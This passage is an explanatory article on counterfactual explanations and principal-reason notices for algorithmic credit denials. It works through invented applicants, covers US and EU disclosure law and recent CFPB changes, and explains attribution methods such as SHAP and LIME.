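# Counterfactual explanations for algorithmic decisions and their limits for people who cannot change the relevant features

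## How a denied applicant is told why

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a decision to be favourable. Banks, employers and public agencies routinely use algorithms to make or inform decisions about people, and they can explain a denial with such a statement: "Had your income been higher, we would have lent to you." US lenders have long used another kind of explanation, a short list of the main reasons for the denial. Either kind can be accurate and still give the person no way to get a different decision, because the facts that weighed most may be impossible for anyone, or for that particular person, to change.

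Credit denials are common. The New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026) found that the rejection rate for US consumers applying for any kind of credit was 16.1 percent over the twelve months to June 2026, down from 23.1 percent a year earlier. That figure includes rejections by both models and loan officers.

### From features to a decision

A scoring model turns a person's features, which are items of information such as income or debt, into a number. Regulation B, the US rule against discrimination in lending published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates an applicant's creditworthiness "mechanically". The CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022), a model letter for lenders to send after a denial, explains that the system gives each item of information a numerical value based on the repayment histories of large numbers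 of customers, and that the application did not earn enough points. The lender approves applicants whose points reach a threshold and denies the rest.

A small invented rule will carry the worked numbers from here on:

Score = income (in thousands of dollars) + 4 × years in current job − debt (in thousands of dollars) − 40 if a bankruptcy is on file

Approval needs a score of 60. Two invented applicants, Ana and Ben, both fall short.

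| | Ana | Points | Ben | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $50,000 | 50 | $66,000 | 66 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Debt | $10,000 | −10 | $10,000 | −10 |
| Bankruptcy on file | no | 0 | yes | −40 |
| Score | | 48 | | 24 |
| Short of 60 by | | 12 | | 36 |

The weights set how much each feature counts relative to the others. A year in the same job raises the score as much as $4,000 of income, and a bankruptcy lowers it as much as losing $40,000 of income. Real models can use far more features and combine them in ways too complex to write on one line, but they also turn the features into a score and the score into a decision.

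Ana can act on her denial. Either $12,000 more income or three more years in her job would raise her score to the 60 she needs. Paying off all her debt would raise it to 58, and she would then need only $2,000 more income. Ben earns more than Ana and has the same debt and time in his job. He would score 64 and get the loan if he had no bankruptcy, which is the only fact in his file that he cannot change.

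Whether an applicant can do anything about a denial depends on the threshold the lender picks as well as on the model's weights. If the lender lowered the threshold to 45, Ana would pass without changing anything, and Ben would still fail. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) point out in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* that a model can leave a person a way to get approved at one threshold but none at a stricter one.

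### Two ways of giving the reason

A US lender that denies an application sends the applicant a letter called an adverse action notice. In it, US credit law requires the lender to name the main factors behind the denial, called principal reasons. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* supplies a checklist that lenders can use, with entries such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", "Length of employment" and "Bankruptcy". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. Ana's notice might list income and length of employment, and Ben's would surely list bankruptcy.

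The other kind of answer is the counterfactual explanation. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives this example: "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved." This gives the applicant a feature (income), a direction (higher) and an amount ($5,000). According to *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025), David Martens and Foster Provost first proposed the idea in machine learning in 2014, to explain why a model had labelled a website as adult content. Their method found the words whose removal would have changed the label. Sandra Wachter and colleagues applied the idea in 2017 to tables of features, the form in which a lender holds its data.

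A counterfactual explanation describes only the model. As Shmueli and colleagues stress, it relies on correlations the model learned from past data, which may not reflect cause and effect. If Ana's income rises to $62,000 and the rest of her file stays the same, the model will approve her, but she may not be any more likely to repay.

For Ana, the obvious explanation is "Had you earned $12,000 more, we would have approved your loan." For Ben, at least two explanations are true. "Had you had no bankruptcy on file, we would have approved your loan" tells him what led to the denial but gives him nothing to act on. "Had you earned $36,000 more, we would have approved your loan" gives him a goal, however distant, but doesn't tell him that the bankruptcy counted. A lender that wants to send him only one sentence has to choose between them, and the arithmetic of the rule doesn't determine which.

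### What the two kinds have in common

Solon Barocas (Microsoft Research and Cornell University), Andrew Selbst (University of California, Los Angeles) and Manish Raghavan (Cornell) start from the need to choose which features to explain in their paper presented at the 2020 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Principal reasons come from credit law and counterfactual explanations from computer science, and the two can give quite different answers about the same denial. Barocas and colleagues call both "feature-highlighting explanations" because they point the applicant to some features instead of disclosing the whole model. Leaving features out is reasonable, since a model may use a very large number of them and a letter that explained them all would overwhelm most readers. But it leaves the lender to decide which features the applicant hears about.

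The paper gives five reasons why such explanations have become popular. A lender can make its model as complex as it likes. It can keep the model secret, which protects trade secrets and makes the score harder for applicants to game. The applicant gets a concrete justification, or exact instructions for next time. Software can generate the explanations, which is otherwise difficult. They also appear to comply with the law in the United States and Europe.

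Against this Barocas and colleagues argue that the explanations are much more complex and subjective than they look, and that their usefulness to applicants depends on four assumptions that are easy to overlook:

1. A change in a feature corresponds to some action in the real world, so that an applicant who reads "earn $12,000 more" can tell what to do.
2. The training data, meaning the past cases from which the lender built the model, are enough to put different features on one scale, so that the lender can say whether $5,000 of income is a larger or a smaller change than a year of employment.
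3. Only this decision matters, and the lender can ignore what a change would do to the rest of the applicant's life.
4. The model is stable over time, monotonic (moving a feature in the recommended direction never hurts the applicant's chances) and binary, with a loan or no loan as the only outcomes and no interest rate to set.

The rule that denied Ana and Ben is monotonic and binary by construction, and it is stable unless the lender changes it. These properties make it a favorable case for counterfactual explanations, but Ben still has a problem.

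Ben's trouble is close to a problem the paper raises. A counterfactual explanation based on whatever is easiest to change might conceal that the decision depended largely on something the applicant cannot change. Worse, it might persuade the applicant that the outcome had been within their control, as the $36,000 sentence could persuade Ben.

The paper relies on argument and hypothetical examples. It includes no experiment and no count of how often real explanations go wrong, and it ends with a call for research into what people do when they receive these explanations. It therefore shows that the assumptions can fail and why, but not how much harm follows in practice.

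### What an applicant can and cannot change

Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to get the result they want from a fixed model. For a loan, that means an applicant can turn a denial into an approval by changing features they can change. Ana has recourse, but Ben may lack it. He might well get his money by persuading a loan officer to make an exception or a regulator to remove the bankruptcy term from the rule. Neither would count as recourse, because the applicant has to get approved by changing their own features while the rule stays the same.

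Usage is looser than that definition suggests. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) collects several rival definitions and proposes its own, under which a person has recourse if they can understand why the lender rejected them and can act to get the loan in future. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that alter what they predict, notes that specialists use "counterfactuals" and "algorithmic recourse" interchangeably. This causes confusion here because Ben can receive a counterfactual explanation ("had you had no bankruptcy on file") without having recourse, which is the ability to act on it.

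Transparency would not fix this. Ustun and colleagues argue that even a simple, transparent model may leave some people without recourse, and that the lender will keep denying them for as long as it uses the model. Ben could read the entire rule, including its weights and threshold, and learn only how much his bankruptcy counted against him. In principle, he could still qualify with, for example, an income of $102,000 or nine more years in the same job. But Ustun and colleagues also warn of models that offer recourse only through drastic changes, such as raising one's income from $50,000 to $1 million a year. Ben would need a smaller raise, but it is still more than half his present income, and whether he could get it depends on things about him that the rule leaves out.

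An unchangeable feature is one that the person cannot alter by any action in the period that matters. This covers three rather different situations.

Applicants cannot change some features through any action, and age is the usual example. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, treat age as a feature that cannot change, while *Dissecting Performative Prediction* treats it as one that can only increase. In practice, the two are the same for an applicant, who cannot speed up or reverse aging. The CFPB explains that Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use age, provided that the system does not treat the age of an applicant of 62 or over as a negative factor. A 22-year-old who loses points for being young can therefore only wait to get older.

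Some other features change only with time. A bankruptcy stays on a credit report for up to ten years, and in certain instances longer, according to the CFPB's *How long does a bankruptcy appear on credit reports?*. An applicant can dispute the entry if it is wrong, but can't make a correct entry expire sooner. Whether the bankruptcy counts as unchangeable therefore depends on when the applicant needs the money. It is unchangeable for someone who needs a car next month, but perhaps not for someone thinking of buying a house in ten years. Years in the current job also build up only with time, though applicants have some control over them because they can decide to stay.

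Some applicants can change features that others cannot, and income is the most important of these here. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, distinguish features that are off limits for everybody from those that a particular person's circumstances put out of reach. They hold that a lender should not assume that every applicant can change their income or the amount they ask to borrow. They argue that an explanation that treats income as changeable for everyone shifts the burden onto the individual and can make a structural constraint look like a personal failing.

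A lender can mark age and bankruptcy as unchangeable without meeting the applicant. It cannot make the same judgment about income. Ana's file, for example, lists her salary but not whether she could earn $62,000. Suppose she looks after a parent and cannot work more hours, and no better-paid job is open to her. Her score would still be 48 and the lender's sentence about the $12,000 would still be true, but she could not get the raise, just as Ben cannot get a clean record.

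## Deciding what the explanation is for and what the law requires

The lender could send Ben either of two true sentences, one about his bankruptcy and one about $36,000 of income, but it must first decide what the letter is for. In their 2017 paper on counterfactual explanations, Sandra Wachter and colleagues named three aims: to help a person understand why the decision was made, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change to get a better result. They thought a single counterfactual might serve all three at once. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue for keeping the aims separate, because an explanation that serves one may not serve another.

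In one example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. The bank would have made the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger, or if the applicant had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. Age weighed most in the decision, so the first counterfactual explains the refusal, but nobody can act on it. The applicant might manage to act on the second, but it leaves out the main reason for the refusal.

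Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use the case to separate understanding from recourse, but it is even more informative about the aim of contesting a decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the US law against discrimination in lending, a scoring system may not count an elderly applicant's age against them (U.S. Code, *Scope of prohibition*). A US lender whose scoring model marked down a 65-year-old for being 65 would therefore have broken the law, and only the first statement would reveal it. An applicant who received the second would start paying off debt without knowing they had a good legal complaint.

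The same applies to errors. Suppose the lender recorded two years in Ana's current job when she has been there for five. Her correct score is 60, and she should have had the loan. A letter that names length of employment gives her a reason to check that entry, whereas "Had you earned $12,000 more" would lead her to seek a raise she doesn't need. The bankruptcy on Ben's record might belong to someone with a similar name. He can dispute it, but he has little reason to look for it unless he knows it counted.

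### Justification and guidance

Barocas and colleagues divide the motives for explaining a denial into justification and guidance. Justification means telling applicants what counted against them because they deserve to know, whether or not they can use the information. Guidance means giving them information they can act on. Both express respect for the applicant's autonomy, understood in the first case as being owed an answer by the lender and in the second as having plans to carry out.

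Principal reasons tend to serve to justify a decision, while counterfactual explanations tend to serve to guide the applicant, and the purpose affects which features the lender picks. To guide applicants, the lender should look for features they can easily change. Barocas and colleagues point out that to justify a decision, the lender may need to name the very features that are hard or impossible to change.

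Ana mostly needs guidance. She is 12 points short, and a notice that lists "income" and "length of employment" doesn't tell her the size of the gap. She might get a $5,000 raise, apply again with a score of 53 and fail a second time. With the counterfactual sentence, she would have known that the raise was not enough.

Ben needs a justification first. His score is half of Ana's although he earns more, and the bankruptcy is the whole reason. Knowing this won't get him a loan this year, but he can check the entry, find out when it will leave his credit report, look for a lender that treats bankruptcy differently, or object to the rule.

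The lender is also better placed to justify its decision than to guide Ben. It can see from its own model what counted against him. To advise him well, it would need to know what he can change, and Barocas and colleagues warn that finding out could involve looking into his health, family situation and plans for further education. People give lawyers such information without feeling that they have lost their autonomy, but a lawyer has a duty to act in the client's interest, and a lender has no such duty to an applicant.

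### Does a lender owe applicants a way to reverse a denial?

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* that the ability to reverse an unfavorable decision is much more than a convenience. If guidance on how to do that were just a courtesy, a lender could drop it whenever it was inconvenient.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano begin with how people plan. Someone might take a training course to get a certificate, use the certificate to get a second job, and save the wages for a holiday in Hawaii. Starting the course makes sense only if the person can trust that each step will lead to the next, or that they can put things right when one fails. A loan is often one of these steps. An applicant may want it to buy a car, need the car to reach a well-paid job, and need the job to support a family, so one denial upsets the entire plan. For people with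 little to fall back on, a small shock can do lasting damage. They cite a New Jersey study of people with suspended driving licenses, 42 percent of whom reported losing their jobs. Of those, 45 percent could not find another job, and 88 percent of those who did reported earning less.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore argue that people need a way to get unfavorable decisions reversed and need to know in advance that they will have one. They call this position recourse. Their definition is broader than that of Ustun and colleagues because it describes a standing power, not just the chance to overturn one denial. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, they compare recourse to friendship. A friend helps you today and would also help you if your luck changed, and much of the value of friendship comes from knowing the second part is true. Pettit calls such goods "modally robust", meaning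 that they provide a benefit across many ways things might have gone. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano consider recourse one of these goods. It lets people plan without constant fear that a single decision will undo everything.

They offer a second argument, from dignity, for readers who don't judge institutions by their consequences. In the Kantian tradition, human dignity rests on the capacity to choose one's own goals and direct one's own life. Both require planning over time, so both depend on recourse.

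The argument is a good explanation of why Ana's $12,000 matters to her, but it is less clear what it requires of a lender writing to Ben. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano define recourse as having a way to reverse the decision and knowing about it, and a letter can supply only the knowledge. If they are right, Ben's complaint is mainly about a rule that leaves him no realistic way to qualify, and rewording the letter would not address it.

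The argument also leaves open which denials a person should be able to reverse. Some applicants can't afford the loan, and approving them would harm both them and the lender. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano base their conclusion partly on the fact that algorithms and bureaucracies make mistakes. That is a strong reason to let people challenge mistakes, but a weaker one to ensure that everyone can change their features until they pass. If the lender has misrecorded Ana's years in her job, she needs the record corrected rather than advice on how to qualify despite the error.

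### The case for putting understanding first

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh take Venkatasubramanian and Alfano as representatives of a "recourse-first" view, which holds that explanations a person can act on are ethically preferable to ones they can't. They defend the opposite, "understanding-first" view and think a lender should above all explain what the decision depended on.

One of Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's objections concerns responsibility. They imagine a fire that spreads through an apartment building because the developer used flammable materials, violating safety regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed several fountain walls. The tenants could act on this in their next apartments, but the explanation is still absurd because it moves attention from the landlord's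 breach to the tenants' furniture. They think that telling the 65-year-old to pay off debt similarly moves attention away from the bank.

The comparison works less well for Ana. The landlord broke the law, while a lender with a sound rule does nothing wrong by requiring a higher income, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that the applicant is sometimes responsible. Their objection applies when the rule itself is open to doubt. But applicants who receive only advice can't tell whether the rule is open to doubt, and this is a good reason to also give them the grounds for the decision.

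Another objection, which gives their paper its title, is that a lender can choose whichever explanation suits it. A complex model may allow thousands of different counterfactuals for one denial, all of them true. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare choosing among them to p-hacking in the social sciences, where researchers, sometimes unintentionally, try analyses until one gives a publishable result. A lender could likewise search for a counterfactual that hides a bias, and could give incompatible explanations to different people. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want developers to register their method of choosing in advance and stick to it, even when an applicant dislikes the result.

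Their proposal is less developed than their criticism. They say an understanding-first explanation should name the "core" reasons for a decision and leave out the peripheral ones, but they offer no method for telling these apart. They suggest looking for features that matter across many applicants. That could miss Ben's bankruptcy, which decided his case, because most applicants have no bankruptcy and the feature would seldom appear in their explanations. They also concede that counterfactual methods may be the wrong tool for finding core reasons, and that a lender could still search selectively among explanations that aim at understanding.

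The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want every applicant to receive the core reasons. Lenders could still add advice, labeled a "recommendation" so that nobody mistakes it for the explanation. They also argue that the point about planning supports their own view, because knowing which possibilities are closed helps a person plan too. Once Ben learns how much the bankruptcy counted against him, he can stop chasing a raise he is unlikely to get and wait to apply again until the entry expires.

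A letter can give both the reasons and a counterfactual, so priority matters mainly when a lender sends only one. In that case, the reasons are the better choice. Both Ben and Ana can use them, the lender can give them without guessing about anyone's life, and they can reveal an error or illegal discrimination. The drawback is that Ana would learn what counted against her but not how much more she needed. This judgment is based on what each kind of letter makes possible, and neither paper measured what applicants do with the letters they get.

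### What US law makes a lender disclose

US law requires lenders to give reasons for a denial but lets them decide whether to offer advice. Under ECOA, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it denies the application, it must either include a statement of "the specific reasons" or tell the applicant of the right to request one within 60 days. The same duty applies when a lender refuses to lend substantially the amount, or on substantially the terms, that the applicant asked for.

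Congress had both justification and guidance in mind. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, finds two goals in the statements of legislators, regulators and courts. Giving reasons should educate consumers, so that they can improve their credit or correct errors, and discourage discrimination, because a lender that has to explain itself will be more careful about its grounds. An officer of one lender has argued that having to give reasons makes developers ask themselves, "Are you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" O'Shaughnessy also cites analysts who doubt that the notices help consumers much, since applicants can rarely act on them.

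Regulation B and the CFPB's official commentary on it, *Comment for 1002.9*, require the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender used a scoring system, it may name only factors in that system, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name such a factor even when the applicant would not see the connection with repaying a loan, as with the age of a car. The regulation does not limit the number of reasons, but the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender may choose among several methods of selecting them.

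A letter that gave Ben only the $36,000 sentence would break these rules because it would omit the bankruptcy, which was plainly a principal reason for the denial. The lender may include that sentence about income alongside the bankruptcy. It cannot avoid its duty by turning Ben away before he formally applies. If he asks about a mortgage and the lender replies that it would not approve one because of the bankruptcy in his record, the CFPB treats that reply as a denial, and the lender must give him a notice.

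The commentary also covers rules under which a single fact, such as bankruptcy, leads to automatic denial. A lender with such a rule must disclose the fact that triggered it. This is the closest US credit law comes to telling applicants that they had no chance, but the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted. Ben's notice would therefore give "bankruptcy" as the reason under either kind of rule. Under the invented rule, he would lose 40 points, which an income of $102,000 would make up, but under an automatic rule no income would be enough. Nothing in ECOA, Regulation B or the commentary requires the lender to tell him which kind of rule it used, or that no change he could make would alter the result.

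The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when the lender relies on information from a credit bureau. According to the Federal Register (2011), the lender must identify the bureau and tell the applicant that they have the right to get a free copy of the report and to dispute its accuracy or completeness. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them.

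Those key factors explain the credit score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision. The CFPB therefore warns that listing them does not satisfy ECOA, and an applicant may receive two different lists. For Ben, the valuable part of FCRA is the right to dispute the report, which he can use to get the bankruptcy removed if it is not his. If it is his, FCRA gives him nothing further, and it does not require the lender to tell him that the entry leaves him no realistic way to qualify.

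### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB had issued two circulars on adverse action notices, explaining how it interpreted the law. Circular 2022-03 covered complex algorithms. As O'Shaughnessy describes it, a lender could not excuse a failure to give proper reasons by saying its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The circular also cautioned that reasons drawn from an approximate model, a simpler stand-in for the one that made the decision, might not be accurate enough. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the CFPB's sample forms.

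Neither is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, among 67 guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final, and NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* adds that the CFPB did not dispute the documents' conclusions.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the withdrawal left the statute and the official commentary untouched, and the duty to give accurate reasons comes from those. Some of the advice about forms also survives. In the August 2026 copy of Regulation B's Appendix C at CustomsMobile, a lender whose reason is missing from the sample form must still add it, or tick "other" and explain. Lenders and applicants have, however, lost the regulator's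 explicit statement that complexity is no excuse.

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists the main changes, and GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives their effective date as July 21, 2026. The largest change removes the "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a seemingly neutral rule that, for example, disadvantaged one racial group much more than others. The CFPB now holds that ECOA does not recognize these disparate impact claims. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the amendments kept the duty to send notices and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

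An applicant will therefore get the same reasons as before but may be able to do less with them. Suppose the bankruptcy term in Ben's rule excluded applicants of his race far more often than others. His notice would still list the bankruptcy, but under the amended regulation the difference in denial rates would no longer give him a claim under ECOA. He would have to show that the lender had treated him differently because of his race, and a one-word reason is poor evidence of that.

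Two lawsuits challenge the amendments. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A separate CFPB rule of May 2026 removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans, so regulators will have less data for comparing the reasons lenders give.

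As passed in 2024, Colorado's law on consequential decisions made with AI would have required a company to tell a person the principal reasons for an adverse decision, and how and to what degree the AI system contributed to it. The person could also have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. The law would not have required the company to tell people when they could do nothing to change the result. The legislature has since amended the law, and the amended version is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

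### What EU law gives a person who asks

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats explanation as part of a person's rights over their data. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but they have to ask for it. A US lender must at least tell applicants, without being asked, that they have a right to reasons.

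Lawyers argued for years over whether these articles give people a right to have a particular decision explained. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of the question on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. The Court held that she could require a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. A complicated formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed the information was a trade secret, it would have to show it to the data protection authority or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

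The Court also suggested that a company might give an adequate answer by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not call it that. The judgment does not restrict this to data the person can change. "Without the bankruptcy, we would have approved your loan" might satisfy it for Ben. A sentence about his income might perhaps satisfy it too, but on its own would poorly convey how the lender actually used his data. Neither the GDPR nor the judgment requires a company to add that the person cannot make the change.

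Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives rights to people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can obtain from whoever used the system a clear and meaningful explanation of its role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. It can cover decisions in which a human took part, which often fall outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems. The "main elements of the decision" would surely include Ben's bankruptcy, but the article does not require the lender to tell him whether he could have done anything about it.

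## Choosing reasons by importance, and why they often cannot be acted on

A US lender must name the principal reasons for a denial, but a score is only a sum of points and doesn't show which features count as reasons. Ana loses 10 points for her debt but owes less than many people who get the loan, so it would be odd to tell her that debt was the problem. A lender has to decide whom to compare the applicant with before it can call any feature a reason.

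### Comparing the applicant with other applicants

The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B suggests two methods for choosing which reasons to give. In both, the lender names the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below a group's average. The group can be all applicants or only those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. A lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

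Suppose applicants who barely pass the invented rule average $62,000 in income, four years in their job and $14,000 in debt, and 5 percent of them have a bankruptcy on file. Their average score is 62.

| | Barely passing, average points | Ana | Ana's difference | Ben | Ben's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 62 | 50 | −12 | 66 | +4 |
| Years in current job | 16 | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 |
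| Debt | −14 | −10 | +4 | −10 | +4 |
| Bankruptcy | −2 | 0 | +2 | −40 | −38 |
| Score | 62 | 48 | −14 | 24 | −38 |

Ana's reasons are income and length of employment, and Ben's are bankruptcy and length of employment. The letters would list these without the numbers, so Ben could not tell that one of his reasons weighs almost five times as much as the other. He also would not learn that two more years in his job, which would bring him level with the group, would earn him only 8 of the 36 points he needs.

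Suppose the lender instead compares Ana and Ben with all applicants, who average $48,000 of income, four years in the job and $18,000 of debt, with bankruptcies on 10 percent of files. The average score is 42. Ben's reasons stay the same, at −36 for bankruptcy and −8 for length of employment. Ana's income is now $2,000 above average, so it counts in her favor, and length of employment is her only remaining reason. Her file and the rule have not changed, and the lender followed the CFPB's suggestions both times.

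Barocas and colleagues point out that neither comparison uses the decision boundary, the line between denial and approval. Both identify the features on which an applicant is most deficient, which may be quite different from the ones on which the applicant nearly qualified. They add that it is unclear whether firms use either method.

### What SHAP and LIME calculate

Subtracting averages works when each feature adds points independently. In many machine learning models, the effect of a debt may depend on income, and the effect of income may depend on another feature. For these models, lenders use feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. Cheon and colleagues describe two such methods, SHAP and LIME, as widely used in lending. The lender scores each feature and lists the top few in the letter.

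Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. It works as follows:

1. Start from the average prediction, which is the best guess about an applicant of whom one knows nothing.
2. Reveal the applicant's features one at a time, and record how far each one moves the expected prediction.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the features, and average the movements for each feature.

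The scores add up to the gap between the applicant's prediction and the average one. The averaging comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive method has all three of these properties: the scores add up to that gap, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

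For Ana, the calculation starts at 42, the average score of all applicants. Revealing her income moves it to 44, her time in the job to 36, her debt to 44 again, and her clean record to 48. The order makes no difference here. While a feature is unknown, the expected score contains its weight times its average value. Once it is known, the score contains its weight times Ana's value. The movement is therefore always

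SHAP score = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

and it doesn't depend on what else is known. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves this formula for any linear model whose features are independent of each other. It is the same calculation as the CFPB's comparison with all applicants. If the features are related, the order starts to matter. Should high earners tend to stay longer in their jobs, revealing Ana's income would also change what one expects about her years of employment, and SHAP would divide the effect between the two.

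Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one around a single prediction. The software makes up many applicants who resemble the real one, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most similar applicants the most influence. It favors a sum with few features and reports those with the largest weights. Because the made-up applicants are a random sample, the scores are somewhat uncertain, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) stresses. The user also has to decide how to measure similarity and how strongly to favor short sums. Lundberg and Lee found that because LIME makes these choices by rule of thumb, its scores can lack one or both of two properties that SHAP scores have: they add up to the prediction, and a feature's score doesn't fall when its contribution grows.

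### How the choice of comparison changes the reasons

A lender can also use SHAP's averaging to compare an applicant with a reference point it chooses, a set of feature values that the model would approve. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe such a method, developed at the bank Wells Fargo, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. The method divides the difference in predicted risk between the applicant and the reference point among the features. For a weighted sum like the invented rule, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. They consider LIME unsuitable when the applicant is far from the reference point, because a simple model fitted around the applicant may not be accurate that far away.

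Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly set the reference at or near the best possible values, which can hide the reason that matters. Suppose the reference is someone with an income of $150,000, 20 years in the job, no debt and no bankruptcy. Ben's shortfalls are then 84 points for income, 72 for length of employment, 40 for bankruptcy and 10 for debt. A letter with two reasons would list income and length of employment and leave out the bankruptcy, even though Ben's income is higher than the average among people who barely pass. This result would be hard to call substantially similar to that of either of the CFPB's comparisons. Nair and colleagues suggest that percentiles such as the median might be a more reasonable reference.

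Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval boundary. A notice has to explain why the lender denied the application rather than approving it, and an applicant who wants to know where they fell short needs to know the standard they missed, which may be far below the level of the best customers. The CFPB's comparison with applicants who barely passed fits this argument.

A lender that compares denied applicants with approved ones near the boundary must still decide which of those to use, and that choice can change the leading reason for a denial. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested this on simulated credit records. They compared each denied applicant first with 50 randomly chosen applicants who had barely passed, and then with the 50 barely passing applicants whom the model treated as most similar.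 The leading reason changed for 32 percent of the denied applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. When they replaced the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation and kept the same comparison group, the leading reason changed for 7 percent.

One of their simulated applicants had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53 percent of the available credit. Compared with the random group, missed payments were by far the largest reason, and credit use counted slightly in the applicant's favor because that group also used 53 percent on average. Compared with the similar group, credit use was the largest reason, because everyone in that group had also missed payments but they used only 27 percent of their credit. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. Real records might also give a different figure from 32 percent.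 Neither group is mathematically preferable, so the lender has to choose one and be able to defend the choice.

Another difficulty arises when two features raise risk only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 units of risk, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other features. Shapley averaging splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 units each to short history and high use, so a letter with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

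Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone fails when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty and an applicant has both. Correcting one fault leaves the penalty in place, so neither would seem to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice count against the Shapley ranking in some cases but do not supply a rule to replace it.

### Measuring whether the reasons could change the result

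All these methods try to identify what counted against the applicant. Cheon and colleagues examined how often the reasons they give include anything the applicant could change to get approved. They define a feature's responsiveness score as the proportion of possible changes to that feature alone that would reverse the denial, and they call a feature responsive if its score is above zero.

Actionability constraints are rules about how features can change, and they determine what counts as possible. For example, a count of late payments has to be a whole number. The method also includes side effects, such as a person getting older as their account history gets longer. A person's reachable set is all the combinations of feature values they could attain under these rules.

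In their small example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor has been denied. The applicant could cut the number of loans to two, one or none. Two of these three changes would bring approval (strangely, cutting to one loan would not), so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor is the only possible change to that feature and would bring approval, so it scores 1, while age scores 0.

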